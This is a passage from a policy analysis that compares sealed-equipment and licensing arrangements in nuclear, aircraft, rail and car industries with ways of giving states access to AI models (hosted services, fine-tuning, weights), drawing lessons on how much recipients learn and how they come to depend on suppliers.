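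ETC makes and installs the centrifuges, and the French company runs the plant. A trade journal article from December 2005, reposted by the campaign group Sortir du nucléaire, quoted Urenco officials saying that Areva would have no access to individual components or design information. Under this arrangement, Areva could own half of ETC but could not look inside the centrifuges in its own plant. It rarely needed to, because this type of centrifuge can spin for years without servicing.

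In the United States, Urenco itself owns and runs the plant, which is in New Mexico. American power companies buy the enriched uranium and have nothing to do with the machines.

No public evidence suggests that either host copied the centrifuges, but neither had much reason to try. Both countries already had nuclear weapons and their own enrichment research, and stealing the design would have damaged relations with close allies. Areva also got what it wanted commercially. Enerzine reported that Areva would keep competing with Urenco to sell enriched uranium.

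Sealing a machine hides its design but does not control how its owner uses it, so preventing misuse also requires treaty terms and inspectors. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) points out that Urenco's founding treaty would not by itself stop Britain from using the technology for military purposes. The treaty's limits apply to states without nuclear weapons and to the joint companies.

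### Russia's plants in China

Under agreements from 1993, 1996 and 2008, China opened four plants with Russian centrifuges and a combined capacity of 1.5 million SWU a year. Russia supplied the machines and technical help, and China built and ran the plants. Many accounts call this a black-box sale, but public sources document the size of the plants much better than how Russia sealed the machines.

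According to Zhang, as the Russian machines arrived, the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) began adapting the technology for domestic production and designing its own centrifuges. It produced its first centrifuge in 2002, five years after the first Russian-equipped plant opened, and started up a demonstration plant in 2010. In 2013 it announced complete independence in enrichment technology. CNNC finished two more large plants in 2023 (Zhang 2023, *China started operation of two new enrichment plants in 2023*).

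Outsiders can only infer how much China learned from the Russian machines. Zhang thinks the Chinese design is likely based on Russian technology. Chinese engineers might have taken a machine apart, or they might have learned enough from running thousands of them. China had also done its own centrifuge research since 1958 and built a pilot plant in the mid-1980s, though the plant worked poorly. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China adds new enrichment facility at the Hanzhong plant* (2018) reports CNNC's claim that it developed a newer generation independently, but CNNC would have reason to say so whether or not it was true.

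The quality of the Chinese machines is also estimated. Zhang calculated from satellite images and published capacities that the plants with Chinese centrifuges produce about 28 SWU per square meter of floor, compared with 20 for the first three Russian-equipped plants. If the machines are stacked equally high in both types of plant, the Chinese centrifuges are about 40 percent better.

Russia sold China only older centrifuge models. The first three plants used sixth-generation machines, and the fourth probably used the seventh and eighth generations. By 2015 Russia was running a ninth generation and testing a tenth. Russia could therefore stay ahead of China technically, but it lost a customer, since the fourth plant was the last under the agreements. China already had nuclear weapons, so Russia mainly risked its commercial advantage.

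### A. Q. Khan and the Dutch subcontractor

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got Urenco's centrifuge designs without buying a machine. From 1972 he worked in Amsterdam for FDO, an engineering firm that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo, translating secret German documents about a new centrifuge. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and a list of the companies that made the parts. Pakistan was enriching uranium by the early 1980s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

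Sealing the centrifuges would not have stopped Khan, because he had the drawings and knew which firms to call. Many of those firms then sold to Pakistan. A customer who breaks open a centrifuge, by contrast, has to work out which alloys it contains and how the makers balanced the rotor.

Stolen knowledge can also spread beyond the country it was first taken to. Zhang mentions reports that Khan gave Urenco technology to China in the early 1980s, although it is unclear whether this contributed much to the pilot plant. If it did, China's later machines might draw on Urenco technology as well as Russian technology.

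A company that supplies sealed equipment abroad needs engineers to install and repair it, and any of them could steal the technology, as A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs. An AI developer's engineers pose the same risk, and some may work for contractors whose security the developer doesn't control.

### The proposal for Saudi Arabia

The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, even in a sealed black box, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). The Washington group opposes the plan to consider supplying it to Saudi Arabia. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 30-year civilian nuclear cooperation agreement. It provides for a two-year joint study of enrichment, after which they could agree to build a plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant could enrich uranium to 5 percent, or to as much as 20 percent after a second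 study.

Press reports describe an enrichment plant that Americans would build and operate, with no Saudi access to the centrifuges. The agreement's published text forbids the transfer of sensitive technical information about enrichment but does not explain how the centrifuges would be sealed off, according to scholars quoted in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*. Two side letters remain secret. The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026) reports that President Trump posted "There will be no enrichment of material!", although the agreement leaves open the option of enrichment.

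The Arms Control Association sees several ways for the technology to leak. American experts could reveal too much during the joint study, before construction starts. The Saudi nuclear regulator might need technical details to judge whether the plant was safe, and the government would have to describe the plant to the IAEA. If relations broke down, Saudi Arabia could seize the plant. In 2018 its crown prince said the kingdom would build a nuclear bomb as soon as possible if Iran did.

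Even a perfect seal would not cover work elsewhere in the country. Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) warns that IAEA inspectors would have no access to Saudi centrifuge research that used no uranium. The energy scholars disagree about how serious such gaps are. One considers the remaining concerns manageable because the United States has an effective veto over enrichment. Another thinks the limits on inspection could be a fatal flaw because they leave so much dependent on Saudi Arabia's promise to cooperate only with the United States.

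If the study recommends against an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could reportedly pursue its own programme or find another supplier after ten years. In early December 2026, senators who opposed the agreement expected a vote on blocking it within days, but The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) described both chambers voting to block it as unlikely. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the agreement should take effect later that month, though the incoming Democratic Congress could still make it hard to carry out.

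### Three arms cases

In 1988 the United States agreed to help Japan develop a fighter, the FS-X, from the American F-16. Members of Congress feared that Japan would use the technology to build a competing aircraft industry, and the United States withheld the source code of the flight-control software. The F-16 is unstable by design, so its computer has to adjust the control surfaces constantly to keep it flying. Japan was giving the aircraft a larger wing and needed software to match. Withholding the code therefore gave Japan a reason to master the skill the United States wanted to protect. Japanese engineers, who had already tested computerised flight control on a modified training jet in the 1980s, wrote their own software. The fighter entered service in 2000 as the F-2.

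Britain contributed about $2 billion to developing the F-35 and expected to be able to maintain and upgrade its aircraft without asking permission. In 2006 its defence procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told US senators that Britain might not buy the fighter otherwise. President Bush and Prime Minister Blair then announced that Britain would have "operational sovereignty" over its F-35s, and Britain stayed in the programme. But in 2009 an American official said no partner would get the source code. British staff instead prepare mission data, such as the radar signatures of enemy systems, at a shared laboratory in Florida. Changes to the core software depend on the American programme, and Britain does not expect its Meteor and Spear 3 missiles to work on the aircraft until the early 2030s.

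Under AUKUS, a security partnership with Britain and the United States, Australia is due to receive nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s. The reactors will arrive as welded units with enough fuel for the life of the submarine. The fuel is highly enriched uranium, which could be used in a bomb, but removing it would be extremely difficult and would put the reactor out of action. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel for the programme. Australian crews are training to run the reactors, which will teach them a lot about operating reactors but much less about how to make them.

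| Buyer and equipment | Can operate | Can maintain | Can modify | Built its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, FS-X | Yes | Yes | Yes, with its own flight-control software | Yes, the withheld software |
| Britain, F-35 | Yes | Partly, within a shared supply system | Mission data, but not the core software | Not at the time |
| Australia, AUKUS submarines | Yes, after training | Yes, except for the sealed fuel | Not the reactor | No, and it has promised not to make the fuel |

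Britain and Japan are developing a fighter with Italy, for service from 2035. Japan requires that it be free to modify the aircraft, which suggests that its experience with American fighters influenced its decision to join the project. But both countries also want to keep their aircraft industries in work, so they might have started the project even if they had full access to American code.

### When a seal holds

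Sealed technology stays sealed longest when the buyer wants only what the equipment produces. France wanted cheap enriched uranium and could get it without understanding the centrifuges. China wanted to be self-sufficient, so it kept developing its own centrifuges even while the Russian ones met its needs. A supplier can learn something about a buyer's intentions from whether the buyer keeps funding its own research.

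It also helps if the buyer never has to open the equipment. A submarine reactor that never needs refueling meets this condition, as does a centrifuge that runs for years without repair. Fighter software does not, because it needs updates when air forces acquire new weapons or face new threats. The buyer must then either wait for the supplier to change the code or write its own.

A buyer needs skill to write its own software, and Japan had that skill. Sealing therefore works best against buyers who would have struggled to copy the technology anyway. It delays a skilled buyer, and the supplier has to use that time to improve its own product, as Russia did.

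### How far the comparison with AI goes

A utility can buy any amount of enriched uranium without learning how to build a centrifuge, but a customer can use a model's answers to train another model, even if an enclave keeps the weights perfectly secret.

Recipients will also want to change a model more often than a submarine crew wants to change a reactor, because they have languages, laws and local records to add. The Florida laboratory resembles hosted fine-tuning because the customer supplies data and the supplier keeps the core system. Under this arrangement, customers can be left waiting when their needs are not the supplier's priority, as Britain was for its missiles.

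A stolen model is also useful sooner than a stolen centrifuge design. Khan had excellent information, but Pakistan still spent years buying parts, building a plant and getting the machines to run. Someone who steals a model's weights and has suitable chips can start using the model the same day.

A hosted model can stay on its owner's premises, so a foreign government can't seize it or take it apart. Providing access to it is like selling a country reactor fuel instead of building a sealed enrichment plant there. In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing and chose to rely on the international fuel market. Saudi Arabia refused the same terms, even though it could also have bought fuel on that market.

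Buyers of nuclear fuel can protect themselves against a cutoff by holding reserves. A power company can store enough fuel to run its reactors for several years while it argues with the supplier or finds another, and an Australian nuclear submarine will carry all the fuel it ever needs. Users of a hosted AI model have no such protection, because they cannot store answers to questions they have not yet asked. A tax office that relied on one would lose the service as soon as the provider cut it off.

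A frontier model in an air-gapped enclave would come closest to a sealed submarine reactor, because it would keep working through a dispute. Cutting open the reactor would put the submarine out of service, and others would eventually notice its absence. But a state that broke into the enclave could copy the model's weights and, if it didn't damage the machine, leave the original running.

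## Licensed technology that became domestic competition

Suppliers of sealed equipment try to keep the buyer from learning how it works. Under a production licence, the buyer pays the supplier to teach it how to make the product. Licensing therefore shows how much a buyer can learn when the supplier cooperates, and how well a supplier can teach some things while withholding others.

### What a licensee learns

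Under a licence, the supplier usually starts by providing drawings that specify the dimensions and material of every part. Its engineers then train the licensee's staff in the details of production, such as the order of the welds or the temperature of a furnace. The first units often arrive complete and the next ones as kits. After that, the licensee makes a growing share of each unit itself while the supplier's engineers check the work. Repetition greatly reduces the labour each unit takes. By an old rule of thumb in aircraft factories, labour per aircraft falls by about 20 percent each time total output doubles, so the 51st takes about 28 percent as much labour as the first.

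The licensee also needs local firms to make parts, and those firms can later supply a purely domestic product. Mechanics learn from repairs which parts fail first, and engineers may then work out why.

Drawings leave out the reasons for a design. A factory can make a bracket 12 millimetres thick without knowing whether a 10-millimetre one would crack, but an engineer designing a lighter version has to know. The answer is in the original designers' calculations and test results, which suppliers often withhold.

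How much a licensee learns also depends on what it already knows. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They cite an experiment in which students who already knew one programming language learned a second much more effectively than beginners did. They argue that brief exposure is not enough, and that a firm can't gain the ability simply by hiring people, because newcomers need time to learn how the firm works. A firm's own research therefore both produces new knowledge and helps its staff understand other people's.

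Cohen and Levinthal also describe "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to tell which developments matter. Returning gets more expensive the longer the firm waits, and it may never catch up.

### China's high-speed trains

In June 2004 China's Ministry of Railways invited bids for trains that could run at 200 kilometres an hour. *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development* (Barrett, 2014) reports that foreign companies had to sign technology transfer agreements with Chinese manufacturers before bidding, put a Chinese brand on the trains, and hand over later improvements as well as their existing technology. Siemens asked for €390 million for its technology and lost the first round. In 2005 it offered lower prices and a fuller transfer, and won an order for 60 faster trains.

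Kawasaki, a Japanese manufacturer, signed a contract for 60 trains in October 2004. Three arrived complete, six came in parts for its Chinese partner to assemble, and the partner built the other 51 in Qingdao. The order was worth 9.3 billion yuan. Lin, Qin and Xie (2016), in *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation*, put the value of the technology transferred at only about 600 million yuan.

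According to Lin and colleagues, a typical contract included blueprints, manufacturing instructions, training for engineers and joint work to adapt the foreign design to Chinese conditions. The suppliers did not transfer the design principles or the data behind them. Chinese engineers had to work these out from the trains to develop new versions.

CSR needed about four years to do without its partner, Kawasaki. In 2008 it ended the cooperation and began building new versions of the train alone. The Chinese state paid for much of the knowledge CSR still lacked. A joint programme launched that year involved 25 universities, 51 laboratories and engineering centres, and more than 10,000 engineers and technicians, according to the World Bank's *China's High-Speed Rail Development*. It led to the Fuxing, a 350-kilometre-an-hour train that entered service in 2017. An export version has run between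 Jakarta and Bandung in Indonesia since 2023.

Kawasaki believed its contract restricted the technology to China, and accused the Chinese of patent theft. The ministry replied that Chinese engineers had changed the trains enough to make them distinctively Chinese. An Alstom executive said in 2010 that about 90 percent of the high-speed technology China was using came from foreign partners or equipment.

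Domestic competition took much longer to develop for some components than for whole trains. In 2017, a Sino-Italian manufacturer still had a near-monopoly in China on high-speed wheelsets (pairs of wheels joined by an axle). Caixin's *Train Wheel-Maker Deal Puts Chinese Firm on Track to Break Monopoly* (2017) reports that a Chinese company bought a German manufacturer to compete with it. At least one Shanghai-based Fuxing train still had German FAG axle bearings in 2023, according to *浅析动车组轴箱轴承滚道剥离产生原因及防控措施* (2025), a Chinese engineering article on bearing failures.

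Independence from foreign suppliers also does not imply technological leadership. Cory (2021), in *Heading Off Track*, judged CRRC, China's state-owned train maker, less innovative than its European and Japanese competitors, and argued that subsidies and a protected home market explained its growth. In December 2026, China's railway operator announced that it had finalised the design of the CR450, a train meant to carry passengers at 400 kilometres an hour. A prototype reached 453 kilometres an hour in tests, according to Xinhua's *China completes design finalization of world's fastest high-speed train* (2026). Speed is only one measure of innovation, but the suppliers of 2004 could not have supplied a train this fast.

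### South Korea's reactors

South Korea bought its first nine reactors from foreign suppliers, starting with a Westinghouse plant that opened in 1978. Korean firms took on more of the construction with each one. In 1987 the American company Combustion Engineering, which had no new orders at home, agreed to supply two reactors at Yonggwang and to transfer its technology over ten years. This licence was broader than the Chinese rail contracts. It included design documents and software, and Korean engineers worked beside the American designers in Connecticut, so they learned to design a reactor as well as build one.

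The Yonggwang reactors entered service in 1995 and 1996. Korean engineers turned the design into a national standard and then enlarged it into the APR1400, drawing on a newer Combustion Engineering design. In December 2009, 22 years after the licence, a Korean consortium won a contract worth about $20 billion to build four APR1400s in the United Arab Emirates.

Korea still depended on foreign companies for the main coolant pumps, the digital control system and the software used to design reactor cores. The first reactor with Korean pumps and controls, Shin Hanul 1, entered commercial service in December 2022.

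Legal dependence has lasted even longer. Westinghouse, which acquired Combustion Engineering's reactor business in 2000, sued in October 2022, arguing that the APR1400 contained its technology and could not be exported without American permission. A US court dismissed the case because only the government could enforce the export rule, but the dispute threatened a Korean bid to build reactors in the Czech Republic. The companies settled in January 2025. Korean newspapers later reported that, for 50 years, the Korean side would buy about $650 million of goods and services from Westinghouse and pay it $175 million in licence fees for each reactor exported.

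Korea could build reactors without Westinghouse but could not easily sell them abroad, because it needed American goodwill and its customers did not want reactors that were the subject of a legal dispute. China had less reason to heed Kawasaki, since its own railways could use thousands of trains and Kawasaki had no comparable power to restrict its exports.

### The Su-27 and the J-11B

China began buying finished Su-27 fighters from Russia in the early 1990s. In 1996 Russia licensed a factory in Shenyang to build 200 more, reportedly for about $2.5 billion. Russia sent kits and continued to make the engines, radar and other electronics itself. The licence also barred China from exporting the aircraft.

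The first J-11, as China calls the aircraft assembled in Shenyang, flew in 1998. After assembling about 100, China stopped ordering kits and said the design no longer met its needs. By then Shenyang was developing the J-11B, which had nearly the same airframe but Chinese radar, missiles and engines. It entered service around 2007, 11 years after the licence. Russia protested, and in 2019 its state defence company, Rostec, publicly accused China of copying Sukhoi aircraft and Russian engines.

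The engine was the hardest part to replace. China's WS-10 was so unreliable at first that many early J-11Bs flew with Russian engines, and China kept buying Russian engines for another fighter, the J-10, well into the 2010s. Chinese mechanics had handled Russian engines for years without learning how to make one. The turbine blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Manufacturers cast each blade as a single hollow crystal, and an engineer who cuts up a finished one can measure its shape and composition but not how fast the metal cooled.

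### Licences that taught little

From the mid-1980s to 1994, workers in Shanghai assembled 35 McDonnell Douglas airliners, largely from American parts. They learned to put an airliner together, but China gained little ability to make engines or flight controls. China's own airliner, the C919, made its first commercial flight in 2023. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025) reports a 2020 count in which American companies made up almost three-fifths of the C919's top suppliers and European companies another third. That had changed only marginally by 2024.

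India had a broader fighter licence than China. In 2000 Russia agreed to let it build 140 Su-30MKIs, descendants of the Su-27, and their engines. Yet when India ordered 240 more of those engines in 2024, it expected their Indian content to average only a little over half. India also had a motive to become independent, since it had been developing an engine for its own light fighter, the Tejas, since the 1980s. That engine never became good enough, and the Tejas uses American ones.

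Car manufacturing in China began with a similar failure. The first joint venture with a foreign car company dates from 1983. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2024) explains that foreign companies used the early ventures to avoid a tariff of about 250 percent by shipping in kits for assembly, and that little technology passed to their Chinese partners. In 1994 the government banned kits, required research centres and local parts, and capped foreign ownership at 50 percent.

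Even so, foreign companies still had about 60 percent of China's market for combustion-engine cars in the first eight months of 2024. Chinese companies did much better in electric cars, with the help of subsidies and rules that favoured domestic batteries. Boullenois and colleagues find that Chinese firms generally advanced most where production needed a lot of capital, the home market was large, or the industry was new and had no established leader. Electric and combustion-engine cars clearly differ only on the last of these conditions.

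### Measuring what passed

Case histories can't show what would have happened without a licence. Three groups of economists have tried to estimate this.

Bai and colleagues used quality surveys of nearly every car model made in China from 2001 to 2014 to look for strengths that Chinese companies shared with their foreign partners. BMW is strong in engines, for example, so its partner's own cars should have unusually good engines if knowledge had passed between them. When a joint-venture model scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect of quality, the Chinese partner's own models scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese companies' models did. The link was stronger where workers moved between the firms or the firms shared parts suppliers.

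The effect is small. The ownership tie accounted for 8.3 percent of the improvement in the Chinese partners' own models, at a time when malfunction rates across all Chinese models fell by more than 75 percent. But the method measures only how much more the partners gained than other Chinese companies, so it leaves out anything the whole industry learned from the presence of foreign companies.

Jiang, Keller and colleagues (2018), in *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer*, studied all international joint ventures in China from 1998 to 2007. Foreign investors chose partners that were already larger and more productive than other Chinese firms, so a simple comparison would exaggerate what the partners learned. After allowing for this, the study still found substantial technology transfer to the ventures and their Chinese parent companies. Other firms in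 the same industry also gained, perhaps twice as much as from factories that foreigners owned outright. Firms that did a lot of research gained the most.

A later version, *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers* by Jiang, Keller and colleagues, found that these wider gains grew after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and eased its joint-venture requirements. Foreign companies may share more when they trust the rules than when the host country forces them to.

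For high-speed rail, Lin and colleagues counted patents. Their "triple-difference" method compares three things at once: years before and after the 2004 transfers, railway-related and other technologies, and cities with and without a train maker that could receive the technology. In simplified form:

effect = (extra growth of railway patents in receiving cities) − (extra growth of railway patents in other cities)

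"Extra growth" here means growth after 2004 beyond that of other technologies in the same cities. It amounted to a 42 percent increase in patents. Without the train makers and their certified suppliers, the increase was still 20 percent, so about half of it came from firms with no direct part in the programme. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times with randomly chosen technologies and found a significant increase only three times.

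The published version of *Does foreign technology transfer spur domestic innovation?* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2021) found that nearby firms also became more productive. Firms working on similar technologies gained most, as would be expected from absorptive capacity, and commercial links with the recipients mattered less. Some of the effect may come from state spending on rail research, which went to many of the same technologies, and the method can't fully separate that spending from the licences. Patents are also a loose measure of capability, since a firm can file many for minor changes.

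### Which conditions carry over to AI

The recipient's existing skills mattered in every success. Korea had experience with nine reactors, and Shenyang had built fighters since the 1950s. Whatever form of AI access a state receives, it needs engineers who can train models. Hosted AI could help teach them, because students can ask a model to explain a method as often as they like, while Kawasaki's engineers could decline to answer. But students also need chips to practice on, and explanation without practice resembles the brief exposure that Cohen and Levinthal thought inadequate.

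In China, one ministry controlled the orders for a large market, so it could make four suppliers compete with each other. A small country buying AI services lacks that power. In an AI bargain, however, the leader mainly wants limits on the recipient's own AI, so a state gains bargaining power from being able to build dangerous models. The states that can demand the broadest access are therefore likely to be those best able to learn from it.

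The forms of access differ most in how much of a licence they resemble:

| What a licensee gets | Hosted AI | Hosted fine-tuning | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | None | None | A finished model, but not its training data or methods |
| Training from the supplier | In using the model | In writing examples and graders | In running and altering the model |
| Repeated production | None | Many rounds of tuning, on the provider's machines | Many rounds, with any method |
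| Repair | Reporting faults | Correcting faults with new examples | Looking for faults inside the model |
| Local suppliers | Software firms | Software and data firms | Those, and data-centre operators |
| Newer versions | While access lasts | While access lasts, with tuning to repeat | Only if the provider delivers them |

By this measure, recipients learn least from hosted AI, but the measure doesn't count what they could gain by distillation. With hosted fine-tuning, they would also learn to prepare data and design tests, skills they could reuse on their own models.

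Weights resemble a complete fighter, engine included, that the recipient can copy for almost nothing without learning how to manufacture it. The recipient still lacks the ability to make a better model, because weights don't reveal the data and methods used to produce them, just as a finished turbine blade doesn't reveal how it was cooled during manufacture. But experiments on weights are much cheaper and faster than experiments on jet engines, so a skilled recipient would probably gain that ability in much less than the 11 years between the Su-27 licence and the J-11B.

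Newer versions of the licensed technology helped China's train makers and Korea's reactor designers keep up with their suppliers. A hosted AI service provides new versions automatically, which gives the recipient less reason to build its own model but also a better model to learn from if it decides to. A leader that delivers weights once and never updates them leaves the recipient with an ageing model and, as Russia found, a motive to replace it.

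The leader could also write lasting terms into a licence for model weights, such as a ban on using them to train successor models without permission. Korea's settlement suggests that such terms can bind a country decades later if it wants to sell abroad and needs the cooperation of the licensor's government. They would bind a country less if it wanted the technology only for its own army.

An AI bargain that barred the recipient from training advanced models would deliberately create lockout. The recipient's engineers would fall out of practice, and leaving the agreement would get harder every year. A government that foresaw this would insist on keeping some research, such as training small models in its own language. Those projects would also preserve the skills needed to build large models.
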